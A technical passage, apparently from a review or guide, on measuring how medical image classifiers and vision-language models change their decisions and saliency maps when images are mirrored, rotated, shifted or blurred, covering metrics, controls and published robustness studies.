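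$$\mathrm{DCR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(Tx_i)\neq d(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each image whose decision changed. A score that creeps from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as much as one that leaps from 0.05 to 0.95, at a threshold of 0.5. The mean absolute change in logit captures the size of the movement:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|z(Tx_i)-z(x_i)\big|$$

Logits are better than scores for measuring change because the sigmoid function compresses differences near 0 and 1. An increase in score from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the logit by 0.71, while an increase from 0.50 to 0.52 raises it by only 0.08. If the software rescales its scores around the threshold, as the TorchXRayVision library does, the tester has to undo the rescaling before computing logits. The signed average change is also useful because it distinguishes a general drop in scores from scatter in both directions.

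It helps to report both how much the probabilities change and how often the decisions change. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, report the rate of changed top predictions and the mean absolute change in probability, because a high rate alone could be due to near-ties between two classes. Reporting only the average change can also hide changed decisions. In the melanoma tests, the median absolute change in probability was only 0.014 across three sets of lesions, yet on one set 16 of 101 lesions crossed the threshold under at least one transformation.

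Those 16 lesions are a worst-case count, because Young and colleagues counted a lesion as inconsistent if any of several rotations, a flip, or a change in brightness or contrast altered the prediction for it. Their 16% is therefore not comparable with the decision change rate for a single mirror flip.

Worst-case results also depend on how many transformations the tester tries. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 per image, combining five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles. A standard network for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, classified 76% of the untouched images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63% under one random transformation, 48% under the worst of ten and 31% under the worst of all 775. However, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that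 a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

Testing only the two ends of the range can miss errors, because the angles that caused them did not form one continuous stretch. A classifier can be right at zero and ten degrees but wrong at four. Following the gradient towards higher error, the usual shortcut for finding harmful changes to pixels, worked poorly for shifts and rotations. The search got stuck at local peaks in the error and left accuracy at 63%, no lower than one random transformation did.

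### Probabilistic robustness

A worst-case test treats an image that fails at one angle in 775 like an image that fails at all of them. Probabilistic robustness is the share of randomly sampled transformations that leave the decision unchanged. For one image,

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=P_{T\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[d(Tx)=d(x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the tester samples, such as the tilts measured in the hospital's archive. The result is only as precise as the sample is large. If none of 100 random tilts changes the decision, the true share of tilts that would change it could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

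*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises robustness across a test set by the average over images and by the share of images whose robustness reaches a set level, such as 99%. An average of 95% could mean that the prediction changes on 5% of tilts for every image, or that it changes on all tilts for one image in 20 and on none for the rest. No image reaches the 99% level in the first case, while 95% of images do in the second. Mirroring has only one version to sample, so an image's robustness to it is either 0 or 1, and the worst-case failure rate equals the decision change rate.

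Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied the measure to PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes from the MedMNIST v2 benchmark collection. They tested two common convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, under blur, pixelation and changes in stain, saturation and brightness, but not under flips or rotations.

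ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the unmodified images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% for saturation, 62.84% and 76.83% for the two directions of brightness change, 66.03% for defocus and 40.20% for motion blur. ResNet-50 scored higher on defocus (72.32%) but about the same on motion blur (40.74%). The researchers conclude that blur is harder for these networks than changes in colour or appearance. This holds for motion blur, but both networks were less robust to one direction of brightness change than to defocus.

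The meaning of 40.20% depends on which images are counted. The study's formula compares each prediction with the true label, while its text describes predictions that stay unchanged. The two agree for images that the network classified correctly at first, and the study follows the *PRBench* protocol, which counts only those. On that reading, about 60% of the sampled motion blurs turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The study also compares these percentages with the accuracy of 90.68%, which is unfair because a perfectly stable network would score 100%. Multiplying 40.20% by 90.68% gives a fairer figure of about 36%, which is how often the network was right both before and after motion blur.

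The study leaves out misclassified images because consistency isn't desirable when the answer is wrong. That makes sense for measuring how reliable correct answers are, but a hospital that wants to know how often a patient's result would change needs all the images. It also needs to know how strong the changes were, and the study names its six kinds of change without stating their strengths. A robustness of 40% would be alarming if the blur were faint, but it might not matter if the images were too blurred for any laboratory to accept.

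### A worked example with invented numbers

A classifier might read one radiograph from each of 1,000 patients, then the mirror images, at the same threshold. If it flagged 200 images each time and its AUROC stayed at about 0.91, a tester who looked only at these overall figures would report that mirroring had no effect.

| | Flagged after mirroring | Not flagged after mirroring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
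| **Flagged before** | 155 | 45 | 200 |
| **Not flagged before** | 45 | 755 | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Forty-five patients lost their flag and another 45 gained one, so the decision change rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 11%. This rate looks small partly because 755 patients were flagged on neither version. Of the 245 patients flagged on at least one version, 37% were flagged on only one.

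Whether the changes did harm depends on the true diagnoses. Suppose 100 of the patients have the disease and the classifier originally flagged 80 of them.

| | Lost the flag | Gained the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **100 patients with the disease** | 15 new errors | 15 corrections |
| **900 patients without it** | 30 corrections | 30 new errors |

The 45 corrections offset the 45 new errors, so sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 87%. Yet the classifier would now miss 15 of the 80 patients whose disease it had caught. The corrections don't help those patients, nor are they evidence that mirroring helps, since the finding is equally present in both versions of the image.

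McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, would detect no net shift here because it compares the 45 losses with the 45 gains. It can detect a shift towards more or fewer flags but can't establish that decisions are stable. Probabilistic robustness under the *PRBench* rule would be 94.8%, because the classifier was right about 860 patients at first and wrong about 45 of those after mirroring. This figure excludes the other 45 changes.

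### Controls

A decision change rate is hard to interpret without controls. Some controls identify which part of a transformation caused the changes, and others measure how often decisions change for reasons unrelated to the transformation.

For rotation, the tester can turn an image by ten degrees and then turn it back. The result is upright, but software has interpolated it twice and its corners are missing. If the classifier's score for this image changes as much as it did for the tilted one, the tilt itself probably didn't cause the change. Two rotations blur the image slightly more than one, so this control can overstate the effect of resampling.

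Placing the same circular mask over the original, tilted and restored images removes the corner differences but hides about a fifth of a square image. To keep the corners, a tester can instead vary the fill, using black, copies of the nearest edge and a reflection of the border. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with black fill lost considerable accuracy when tested with reflected borders, and vice versa. They also trained networks on photographs with a black margin wide enough to keep all the content in the frame. Rotations and shifts still caused many errors, so lost content could not have been the only cause.

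Masking the side marker on a radiograph can change the prediction because the classifier was using the marker, or because a grey box is unfamiliar. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers between radiographs with and without COVID-19, they also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the output significantly more, so cutting and pasting alone could not explain the effect. A tester who masks markers should likewise mask an equally large patch elsewhere.

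Shifting an image by one pixel, a change nobody can see, shows how unstable the classifier's predictions are. Azulay and Weiss found that shifting or rescaling a photograph by one pixel could change the top prediction in up to 30% of cases, depending on the network and on how they prepared the image. The shift has to be one pixel at the network's input size, because resizing would shrink a one-pixel shift of the full-size radiograph to a fraction of a pixel. If a one-pixel shift changes 6% of decisions and a five-degree tilt changes 7%, the classifier is only slightly more sensitive to the tilt than to the invisible shift.

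Repeat radiographs of the same patient show how much a network's decisions vary in ordinary practice. In *Reproducibility of abnormality detection on chest radiographs using convolutional neural network*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2020) collected 248 pairs of chest radiographs taken within a week of each other. Radiologists had confirmed that the disease had not changed, but the two images could still differ in angle, position and quality. At the chosen threshold, their network, which draws boxes around findings, missed 17% of the nodules on one image of a pair after finding them on the other. *Short-term Reproducibility of Pulmonary Nodule and Mass Detection in Chest Radiographs* compares four networks with two radiologists on 121 such pairs.

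Repeat images can also reveal variation that software transformations miss. In the melanoma tests, repeated photographs from one visit produced conflicting answers for 24 of 79 lesions, about twice the share produced by the transformations. Some of those photographs differed in angle or magnification, which software can only partly reproduce.

The last control is a retrained model. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained the chest radiograph network CheXNet 50 times and varied only the order of the training images. AUROC on the full test set hardly changed, but the scores for individual radiographs varied widely. One radiograph ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile for pneumonia across training runs. On average, the highest score a radiograph received for a finding was more than ten times the lowest.

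Disagreement between training runs can serve as a control. The tester compares the decisions of two runs on the same untransformed images, setting each threshold by the same rule on separate data. Comparing one mirror flip with the full spread of 50 runs would be unfair, because the spread grows with the number of runs. If two runs disagree on 12% of patients and mirroring changes the decision for 9%, mirroring causes less inconsistency than the chance choice of which run to release, but this is little reassurance about the classifier.

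### A mirror test for chest radiographs

Mirroring a chest radiograph moves the finding to the other side and reverses both the anatomy around it and the side marker. Comparing only the original and mirrored images doesn't show which of these changes affected the prediction. Testers can find out by changing the anatomy and the marker separately.

| Anatomy | Side marker | Compare with | What the difference measures |
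|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As taken | | Starting point |
| Original | Masked | Original, marker as taken | Presence of a marker |
| Original | Reversed letter in the opposite corner | Original, marker as taken | Reversal of the marker alone |
| Mirrored | Kept, so reversed with the image | Original, marker as taken | Full effect of a mirrored file |
| Mirrored | Masked | Original, marker masked | Anatomy and side of the finding |
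| Mirrored | Corrected: legible and in its usual corner | Original, marker as taken | The same, with a familiar marker present |

The "corrected" letter imitates a digital marker that software adds after an accidental flip. The tester should also record what each original marker looks like. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites an audit in which only 32% of images had a correctly placed marker. Images without a marker are useful because they need no masking.

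Comparing logits can show whether the effects add up. Suppose that reversing only the marker lowers the logit by 0.3 and mirroring only the anatomy lowers it by 0.5. If the two effects are independent, mirroring the whole image should lower it by 0.8. A much smaller drop would suggest that the classifier responds to a mismatch between marker and heart, which occurs when only one of them is reversed.

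The finding still moves with the anatomy, so separating their effects requires comparing patients with and without a pneumothorax. In a normal chest, which has no finding, any change in the pneumothorax score comes from the anatomy or the marker. If the score changes much more in patients who have a pneumothorax, the classifier's response to the finding itself depends on which side it is on. Unmirrored images can help check this, because a classifier that stops detecting right-sided pneumothoraces when mirroring moves them to the left may also miss more of those that are actually on the left.

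The tester should repeat all of this with models trained with and without mirror flips, using the same data and several training runs of each. Mirroring removes no information from the image, so if the changes disappear in the models trained with flips, the likely cause is unfamiliarity with mirrored images. Those models will also have learned from markers with reversed letters. To separate familiarity with mirrored anatomy from familiarity with mirrored markers, the tester can train a further pair of models with the markers masked.

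The final part of the test uses radiographs of real patients with dextrocardia, because mirrored images only approximate them. The tester should confirm each case with earlier images or an ultrasound scan, and separate patients with situs inversus totalis from those with isolated dextrocardia. The tester can then mirror the situs inversus radiographs to give them the usual layout. If the classifier misses a pneumonia on the true image but finds it on the mirrored one, the unfamiliar layout is the likely reason. Such patients are scarce enough that, at the prevalence found in Beijing's check-up programme, a collection the size of ChestX-ray14 would include about three with fully mirrored organs. A tester would therefore have to gather cases from many hospitals and report them individually.

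## What tests of predictions have found, and why answers change

Skin photographs, which have no fixed orientation, provide the clearest evidence that small changes to an image alter a classifier's answers.

### Skin lesions

The melanoma models that Young and colleagues tested were as good as dermatologists by the usual measures. Each model averaged the predictions of five convolutional networks of a common design, SE-ResNet-50, trained on everyday photographs and then on skin images. Rotations, a mirror flip and changes in the brightness or contrast of the images still produced wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. The 16 inconsistent lesions out of 101 come from one of these test sets, a set of photographs that clinics had sent to dermatologists for remote diagnosis.

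These networks choose between only two answers, so if the answer for a lesion changes when its photograph is transformed, one of the answers must be wrong. Sometimes the network is wrong about the original photograph and right about the transformed copy. The share of patients whom a transformation would harm may therefore be smaller than the share with inconsistent answers.

The result surprised the researchers because they had trained the networks with the same kinds of transformation. They suggest this happened because training can include only some of the infinitely many possible rotations, but that is probably not the whole explanation. A network that handles tilts of 10 and 12 degrees should also handle 11, unless something makes its output change abruptly in between.

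Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, also found that changes people hardly notice can affect networks that classify skin lesions. They tested three remedies on artificial and natural changes. All three reduced the instability without removing it, and the improvement on natural changes was minor. A classifier stabilised against software rotations may therefore pass a test that uses such rotations and still classify two photographs of the same mole differently.

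Malik, Yousaf and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification*, report that artificial changes such as rotation and zooming switched the answer between melanoma and benign in 3.5% to 12.2% of cases. They cite a paper by Argenziano and colleagues for this range, and also for a checklist that dermatologists use. But the range probably comes from Maron and colleagues, whose experiment matches the one described, with one set of artificial changes and one of natural changes. It isn't directly comparable with the 6.5% to 22% above, because Malik and colleagues don't say whether it counts single transformations or the worst of several.

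### Dental and chest radiographs

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fully automated film mounting in dental radiography*, trained a ResNet-101 network to sort dental X-ray images into 32 areas of the mouth. They then tested it on X-rays of a real human skull, tilting the film relative to the X-ray tube. Accuracy fell from 0.981 with the film aligned to 0.964 at 5 degrees, 0.950 at 10 degrees and 0.937 at 15 degrees. The error rate more than tripled, from 1.9% to 6.3%.

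This result is weak evidence of how a classifier would handle a rotated chest radiograph. The network's task is to recognise a position, and tilting the film changes the projection, whereas rotating a finished picture does not. In one of the errors, a 15-degree tilt of the tube made the image resemble the standard view of the upper front teeth, and the network classified it as that view, as a dentist who saw only this image might have done.

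Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) built *CheXphoto*, a collection of chest radiographs photographed with phones or altered by software to imitate effects such as tilt and glare. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight chest radiograph models on phone photographs. All eight performed significantly worse than on the original files, but only three performed significantly worse than radiologists on average. A phone photograph combines slanted perspective, glare, blur and resampling, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

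*MedProbCLIP* (Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rotation separately, on four models that match chest radiographs with written reports by converting both into lists of numbers and finding the closest match. The test measured how often the correct report was among a model's top 1, 5, 10 or 100 choices. All four models got worse as the rotation increased. The researchers' own model, which also estimates how uncertain each match is, generally declined more slowly than two of the others. The remaining model, CLIP, was competitive at extreme angles.

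The researchers link CLIP's result to its earlier training on everyday photographs, but this can't explain why CLIP differed from the other three models, because they started all four from the same pretrained weights. Finding the right report also differs from making a diagnosis. Many reports describe the same disease in similar words, so a tilt could change the top match without changing the diagnosis. Even on unaltered images, the best model ranked the correct report first only 21% of the time.

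None of these studies measured how often a chest classifier changes its diagnosis when a radiograph is mirrored or tilted by a few degrees, and none compared the saliency maps of original and mirrored chest radiographs. Lee and colleagues showed that a network can recognise a mirrored chest, but they did not measure how often mirroring changes a disease classifier's answer. A hospital that needs these numbers has to measure them on its own classifier.

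### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take images and a written question and generate a written answer. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, including X-ray, CT, endoscopy and retinal images. The "flip" in the name of its benchmark, VISFLIP, means a changed answer, not a mirrored image. One test rotates the image by 1.5 to 4 degrees in either direction and fills the corners with a reflection of the border.

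| Change to the image | Qwen3-VL-8B, 192 questions | Gemma-3-12B, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 1.5 to 4 degrees | 57.3% of answers changed | 63.0% |
| Contrast and brightness curve | 58.3% | 51.0% |
| Slight blur | 44.3% | 38.5% |

These percentages are much higher than the chance that one slightly crooked image gets a different answer. For each question, the researchers tried random variants until they found one that changed the answer, and gave up after 15 without a change. If each variant has the same chance $p$ of changing the answer, the share of questions with at least one change is

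$$1-(1-p)^{15}$$

If $p$ is 6%, this share is 60%. If some questions are much more fragile than others, the average chance for a single rotation must be above 6% to give the same share. The true rate for one rotation could therefore be about 6% or well above it.

The outputs usually diverged where the model's two most likely options for the next word or word fragment were close in probability. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and type of change, the gap between those two probabilities was below 0.3 at 93.0% of the points where outputs diverged, but at only 11.7% of other points. One different word early on can then lead the rest of the reasoning to another conclusion. Random variation in the software doesn't explain the differences. The models always chose the most probable next word, and when the researchers repeated one complete setting, all 1,040 outputs matched the first run.

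The researchers tested larger models only on physics questions, again with 15 variants per image, each with slightly altered exposure. The answer changed for 9.6% of questions with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. The larger models were more stable, but the test did not include rotations or medical images.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes rotation, scaling and shifts among 40 kinds of image change, and tested five models on medical questions. Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 percentage points on altered ones. The other four models each lost less than 8 points. These results pool many kinds of change, so they don't show the effect of rotation alone. Motion blur and Gaussian blur caused the largest losses, about 8 points each. That is hard to reconcile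 with Gemini's much larger loss, unless the comparison between kinds of change left Gemini out.

The benchmark also sets the strength of each change using structural similarity, a measure that compares two images at matching positions. The measure suits blur better than rotation. Even a slight rotation moves edges, so it can count as severe although all the anatomy is still clearly visible.

The slices of a scan can also be reordered without changing the slices themselves. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, gave four models brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had metastases, which spread there from elsewhere. The models could choose either diagnosis or answer "unsure". Reversing the slice order changed the answer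 for from 5.6% of patients (GPT-5.4 on contrast-enhanced scans) to 48.9% (MedGemma-27B on T2 scans, another type of MRI).

For MedGemma on T2 scans, swapping the order in which the prompt named the two diseases had an even larger effect, changing 67.8% of answers. The model was right about only 47.8% of those scans with the normal order, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses. A tester who finds such a model unstable under a transformation should therefore also try rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. If both change the answers equally often, the model isn't especially sensitive to the transformation.

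### Answers based on expected anatomy

Some vision-language models answer questions about left and right from their knowledge of normal anatomy instead of the image. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your other Left!* with GPT-4o and three open models of the same period. They randomly rotated and mirrored 4,878 abdominal CT slices and asked about the relative positions of two organs, such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. The prompt instructed the models to rely on the image and not on anatomy.

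On questions about left and right, GPT-4o was correct 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then scored the same answers against normal anatomy, and 75.7% were correct. Pixtral's scores were 50.8% and 57.4%, a weaker version of the same pattern.

To test whether the organ names were responsible, the researchers placed a letter on each organ. GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time when the question included both names and letters, and more than 85% of the time when it included only letters. The model could evidently locate the letters, but the names lowered its accuracy. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro showed no clear sign of relying on anatomy. They did poorly even with markers on a blank white image, so they had trouble with relative positions in general.

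A model that answers from typical anatomy instead of the image can still be right about the patient. If a patient's liver is on the right, it remains on the patient's right however software turns the slice. But relying on typical anatomy is dangerous when a patient has situs inversus, in which the organs are mirrored, because the model would describe the usual layout instead of the real one. Ignoring the image can also make a model look stable, because its answer stays the same after a mirror flip. Tests should therefore include questions whose correct answer changes when the image is flipped.

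Removing the evidence is another way to check whether a model uses the image. Khoramfar and colleagues took out every slice that contained the tumour or the swelling around it, so the right answer was "unsure". On contrast-enhanced scans, MedGemma still named one of the two diseases in 76.1% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 26.7%.

### Side markers and printed text

A mirror flip reverses the anatomy and the side marker, moves the finding relative to the image borders, and changes which pixels remain when the network shrinks the image. Any of these changes can alter the score, and testers need to separate them because they require different fixes.

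Side markers become shortcuts when they differ between patients with and without the disease. This can easily happen when developers collect the two groups' images from different hospitals, as they did for many COVID-19 classifiers in 2020. Hospitals use different letters, fonts and positions, so the marker can reveal where an image came from and therefore which label it probably has. DeGrave and colleagues found that saliency maps for such classifiers often highlighted markers and other text, and that the classifiers performed much worse on images from other hospitals.

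If a classifier has learned to associate a particular letter in one corner of the image with disease, mirroring the image removes that cue, and the score may fall even though the lungs show the same disease. A reversed letter can also happen to resemble a marker from the other group, which would change the score.

A tester can check whether the shortcut exists by cropping the marker's corner from each image and training a small network to predict the disease from these crops alone. An AUROC well above 0.5 on new patients means that the corners contain information about the label. Only masking or swapping the markers in the full images, with the usual control patch, can show that the original classifier uses this information.

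### Zero padding at the image border

Convolutional networks can also learn where something is in the frame. A filter three pixels wide uses the neighbours on both sides of a pixel, but pixels in the first column of an image have no left neighbour, so most networks add a border of zeros, called zero padding. If a filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from the pixel itself, and every pixel in a row has the value 5, the result is 0 everywhere except in the first column, where it is $5-0=5$, which marks the left border of the image.

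Later layers can carry this signal inwards and combine it with other patterns. A deep filter can then respond to a bright patch near the left border but not to the same patch near the right border. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) demonstrated this by placing the same picture in either the top left or the bottom right corner of a black image. A network with a single 5×5 filter learned to distinguish the two positions perfectly.

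Padding can stand out even against a black background. In TorchXRayVision's pixel scaling, zero is mid-grey, so the padding forms a grey frame around the black background. A classifier could use this frame to learn, for example, that an enlarged heart usually reaches a certain distance from the right side of the image. Shifting or mirroring an off-centre chest would then change the score.

Vision transformers, the type of network that Elallaf and colleagues used, get position information more directly. They cut the image into square patches and add a code for each patch's position, so moving an organ to another part of the image changes the codes added to its patches.

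### Aliasing when the network shrinks the image

Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps several times, often by keeping one value out of every two. If the pattern is too fine for the coarser grid, the result depends on exactly where the pattern falls on that grid. This is called aliasing. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates it with a row of eight values and an operation that keeps the larger value of each pair:

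| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Shifted by one position | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

The shift doesn't change the pattern, but it doubles the average output from 0.5 to 1. Later layers therefore receive different values, which can change the final score.

A DenseNet-121 reduces an image from 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, a factor of 32 in each direction. Only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one in 1,024 possible shifts, are certain to line up with all the grids inside the network. Other shifts may leave the score nearly unchanged, but the network's design doesn't guarantee it. Azulay and Weiss use this reasoning to explain why moving a photograph by one pixel can change the top prediction.

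Rotation also moves fine detail to new positions on the pixel grid, by different amounts in different parts of the image. Aliasing could therefore make a classifier's score change sharply between rotations of 10 and 11 degrees, even if training included many rotations. Aliasing may explain some of the instability in the melanoma networks, although Young and colleagues did not test for it.

Mirror flips can cause aliasing too. Suppose a layer keeps columns 1, 3, 5 and so on of an image 224 columns wide. After a mirror flip, these positions hold the original columns 224, 222, 220 and so on, so the layer keeps the half of the columns that it previously discarded. Shifting the mirrored image by one pixel makes the layer keep the odd-numbered original columns again. If this shift alone changes the score a lot, aliasing probably accounts for part of the mirror effect.

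A single experiment can separate aliasing from the effect of zero padding in networks that average their last feature maps, such as DenseNets and ResNets. The tester shrinks a radiograph slightly, places it on a black square of the network's input size with margins of more than 32 pixels, then moves it sideways one pixel at a time and records the logit at each position. The whole radiograph stays in the frame, and the background stays black.

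If the logit jumps up and down with each one-pixel shift, the likely cause is aliasing. At a shift of exactly 32 pixels, the grids line up again, so aliasing should no longer contribute. Any difference from the starting value is then due to the image's new distance from the borders. The usual remedy for aliasing is to change how the network shrinks its feature maps. Border effects need different padding or more varied positions in training.

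### Layouts that are rare or absent in training

A network learns from combinations that occur in its training images, such as a heart on one side and a stomach bubble below it. It may not respond suitably to a combination that was absent from those images, even if each part was present. Training with transformed copies doesn't fully solve this problem. Azulay and Weiss found that it made networks stable mainly on images that resembled typical training images.

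In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) turned an image of a liver abscess upside down and measured how well the model BiomedCLIP matched it with its caption. The similarity fell from 0.4587 to 0.3061. The researchers suggest this happened because the model had learned from images in standard positions, but a single image can't establish that.

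*Addressing Chest Radiograph Projection Bias in Deep Classification Models* (Pereira, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) provides much stronger evidence on a related difference, the direction of the X-ray beam. Radiographers usually image standing patients from back to front, and patients who can't stand from front to back. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise 14 findings in ChestX-ray14. Without changing the features the network had learned for disease, they then added an output to identify the beam direction from them. This output reached an AUROC of 0.993, higher than the network achieved for any finding.

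The network also detected some findings much more often in one type of image than in the other:

| Finding | Share of cases imaged back to front | Sensitivity, back to front | Sensitivity, front to back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 85% | 82% | 55% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 12% | 52% | 90% |
| Infiltration (a vague shadow in the lung) | 47% | 43% | 82% |
| Effusion | 49% | 83% | 84% |

The researchers conclude that the network performs worse on images taken with the beam direction that is rarer in training. Hernia and edema fit this explanation, although each test set held only about seven hernias imaged front to back. Infiltration doesn't fit well, because its cases are split almost evenly between the two directions and the gap is still 39 points.

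How often each finding occurs in each type of image may explain more. About 65% of images without a finding were taken from back to front, so infiltration is more common among front-to-back images. A network that recognises the beam direction can raise its infiltration score for that reason alone. Effusion is also more common among front-to-back images, but the network recognises it much better, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.72 for infiltration, so it may depend less on the beam direction. If so, shortcuts have the greatest effect on findings that are hard to see.

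The extra output shows that the features contain the beam direction, but not that the disease scores depend on it. Pereira and colleagues therefore trained a second network to recognise disease while discarding information about the beam direction. The average gap in sensitivity fell from 18.2 to 9.7 percentage points, while the average AUROC dropped only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.837. This suggests that the first network had used the beam direction.

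A tester can use the same method for mirror flips by training an extra output to tell original images from mirrored ones. If that output does no better than chance, the classifier's features are probably much the same for both. If it separates them easily, the tester still has to find out whether the disease scores depend on the difference, for example by comparing classifiers trained with and without mirror flips.

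The TorchXRayVision networks were trained with rotations of up to 45 degrees. If their scores change mainly because the angles are unfamiliar, the changes should stay small up to about that limit and then increase sharply. Changes that are already common at two or three degrees would suggest another cause, such as aliasing.

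## Testing whether the saliency map moves with the image

A classifier can give the same answer after a transformation but base it on a different part of the image. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows an everyday photograph in which a shift moved the bright part of the saliency map from a motorcycle to the road. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration present a framework whose first requirement for a medical heatmap is consistency under small changes. They add that a consistent map can still highlight the wrong place.

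### The procedure

The tester chooses one label, computes its map for the original and the transformed image, undoes the transformation on the second map, and compares the two. In the earlier notation, the aligned comparison is between

$$M(x)\quad\text{and}\quad T^{-1}M(Tx)$$

The tester has to compute both maps for the same label. Much software computes the map for whichever class scores highest, so if the prediction changes from "pneumonia" to "normal", the tester would be comparing maps of two different outputs. Labels that name a side are an exception. After a mirror flip, the map for "left effusion" on the original image should be compared with the map for "right effusion" on the mirrored image.

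It is also better to compute the saliency map from the logit than from the score. The gradient of a sigmoid score is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a score of 0.99. Two images with the same evidence in the same places could therefore have score maps that differ 25-fold in strength.

Lago and colleagues rotated a heatmap back to its original position to show how a 50-degree rotation had changed it. Any numerical comparison also requires aligning the two maps. Jiao and colleagues state the condition by transforming the first map instead of restoring the second. The two methods give the same result for a mirror flip, but for a rotation, interpolation blurs a different map in each, so the tester should report which map was transformed.

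Some software combines the saliency maps of an image and its mirror image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, flipped the mirror image's map back and averaged it with the map of the original radiograph. Mirroring the input only swaps the two maps in this average, so the combined map passes a mirror test however unstable the network is. Testers have to switch off the averaging to measure how stable the network itself is under mirroring.

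### Three ways to compare two maps

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps $a$ and $b$ in small windows at matching positions, and then averages over the windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. They also give a score of 1 to any window that is empty in both maps. Suppose each map has a single bright patch covering 5% of the image, and the two patches are far apart. About 90% of the windows are empty in both maps, so the SSIM is close to 0.9 even though the maps highlight completely different regions as evidence.

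Rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) orders the cells of each map from faintest to brightest and compares the two orders. With $n$ cells, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Every cell counts equally, including the faint background that readers ignore. If two maps of 100 cells have the same five brightest cells in the same order, but the other 95 are ordered at random, $\rho$ is only about 0.14. Conversely, two maps that both rank the chest above the black border can correlate well even though their brightest patches lie in different lungs.

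The overlap of the top regions, also called intersection over union (IoU), uses only the brightest cells, such as the top 10% of each map. With $A$ and $B$ for these two sets of cells,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of the highlighted regions is closest to what a radiologist would check by eye, but it is 0 whether a small patch moves to the next rib or to the opposite lung, so it helps to report the distance between the two peaks as well. Large regions also overlap by chance. Two random sets that each cover 10% of the image have an IoU of about 0.05, and two that each cover 50% have an IoU of 0.33. In one network that Jiao and colleagues tested, the highlighted regions covered 55% of the image on average, which would give an IoU of about 0.38 by chance. Their stability measure is an IoU with a penalty for oversized regions.

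It is hard to justify a general cut-off for any of these measures. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin image classifiers, treated a Grad-CAM map as unstable if its average SSIM fell below 0.7 when faint noise was added to the image. By that rule, 744 of 3,000 images (24.8%) had unstable maps. The median was 0.766, so a slightly higher cut-off would have marked half of the images as unstable.

Reference values from the tester's own data are more useful. For a lower reference, the tester can compare the maps of different patients for the same label. These unrelated maps will be somewhat alike because all chests fill the frame in much the same way. The comparison also reveals patterns that come from the network's design. According to *DAVE* (2026), maps from vision transformers often contain grid-like artefacts from the division into patches, and these stay the same from one image to the next. A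 regular grid looks nearly the same after a mirror flip, so it raises the similarity of any two maps. For an upper reference, the tester can compute the map of the untransformed image twice and compare the results, which shows how much the maps vary when a method uses random samples.

### A small grid example

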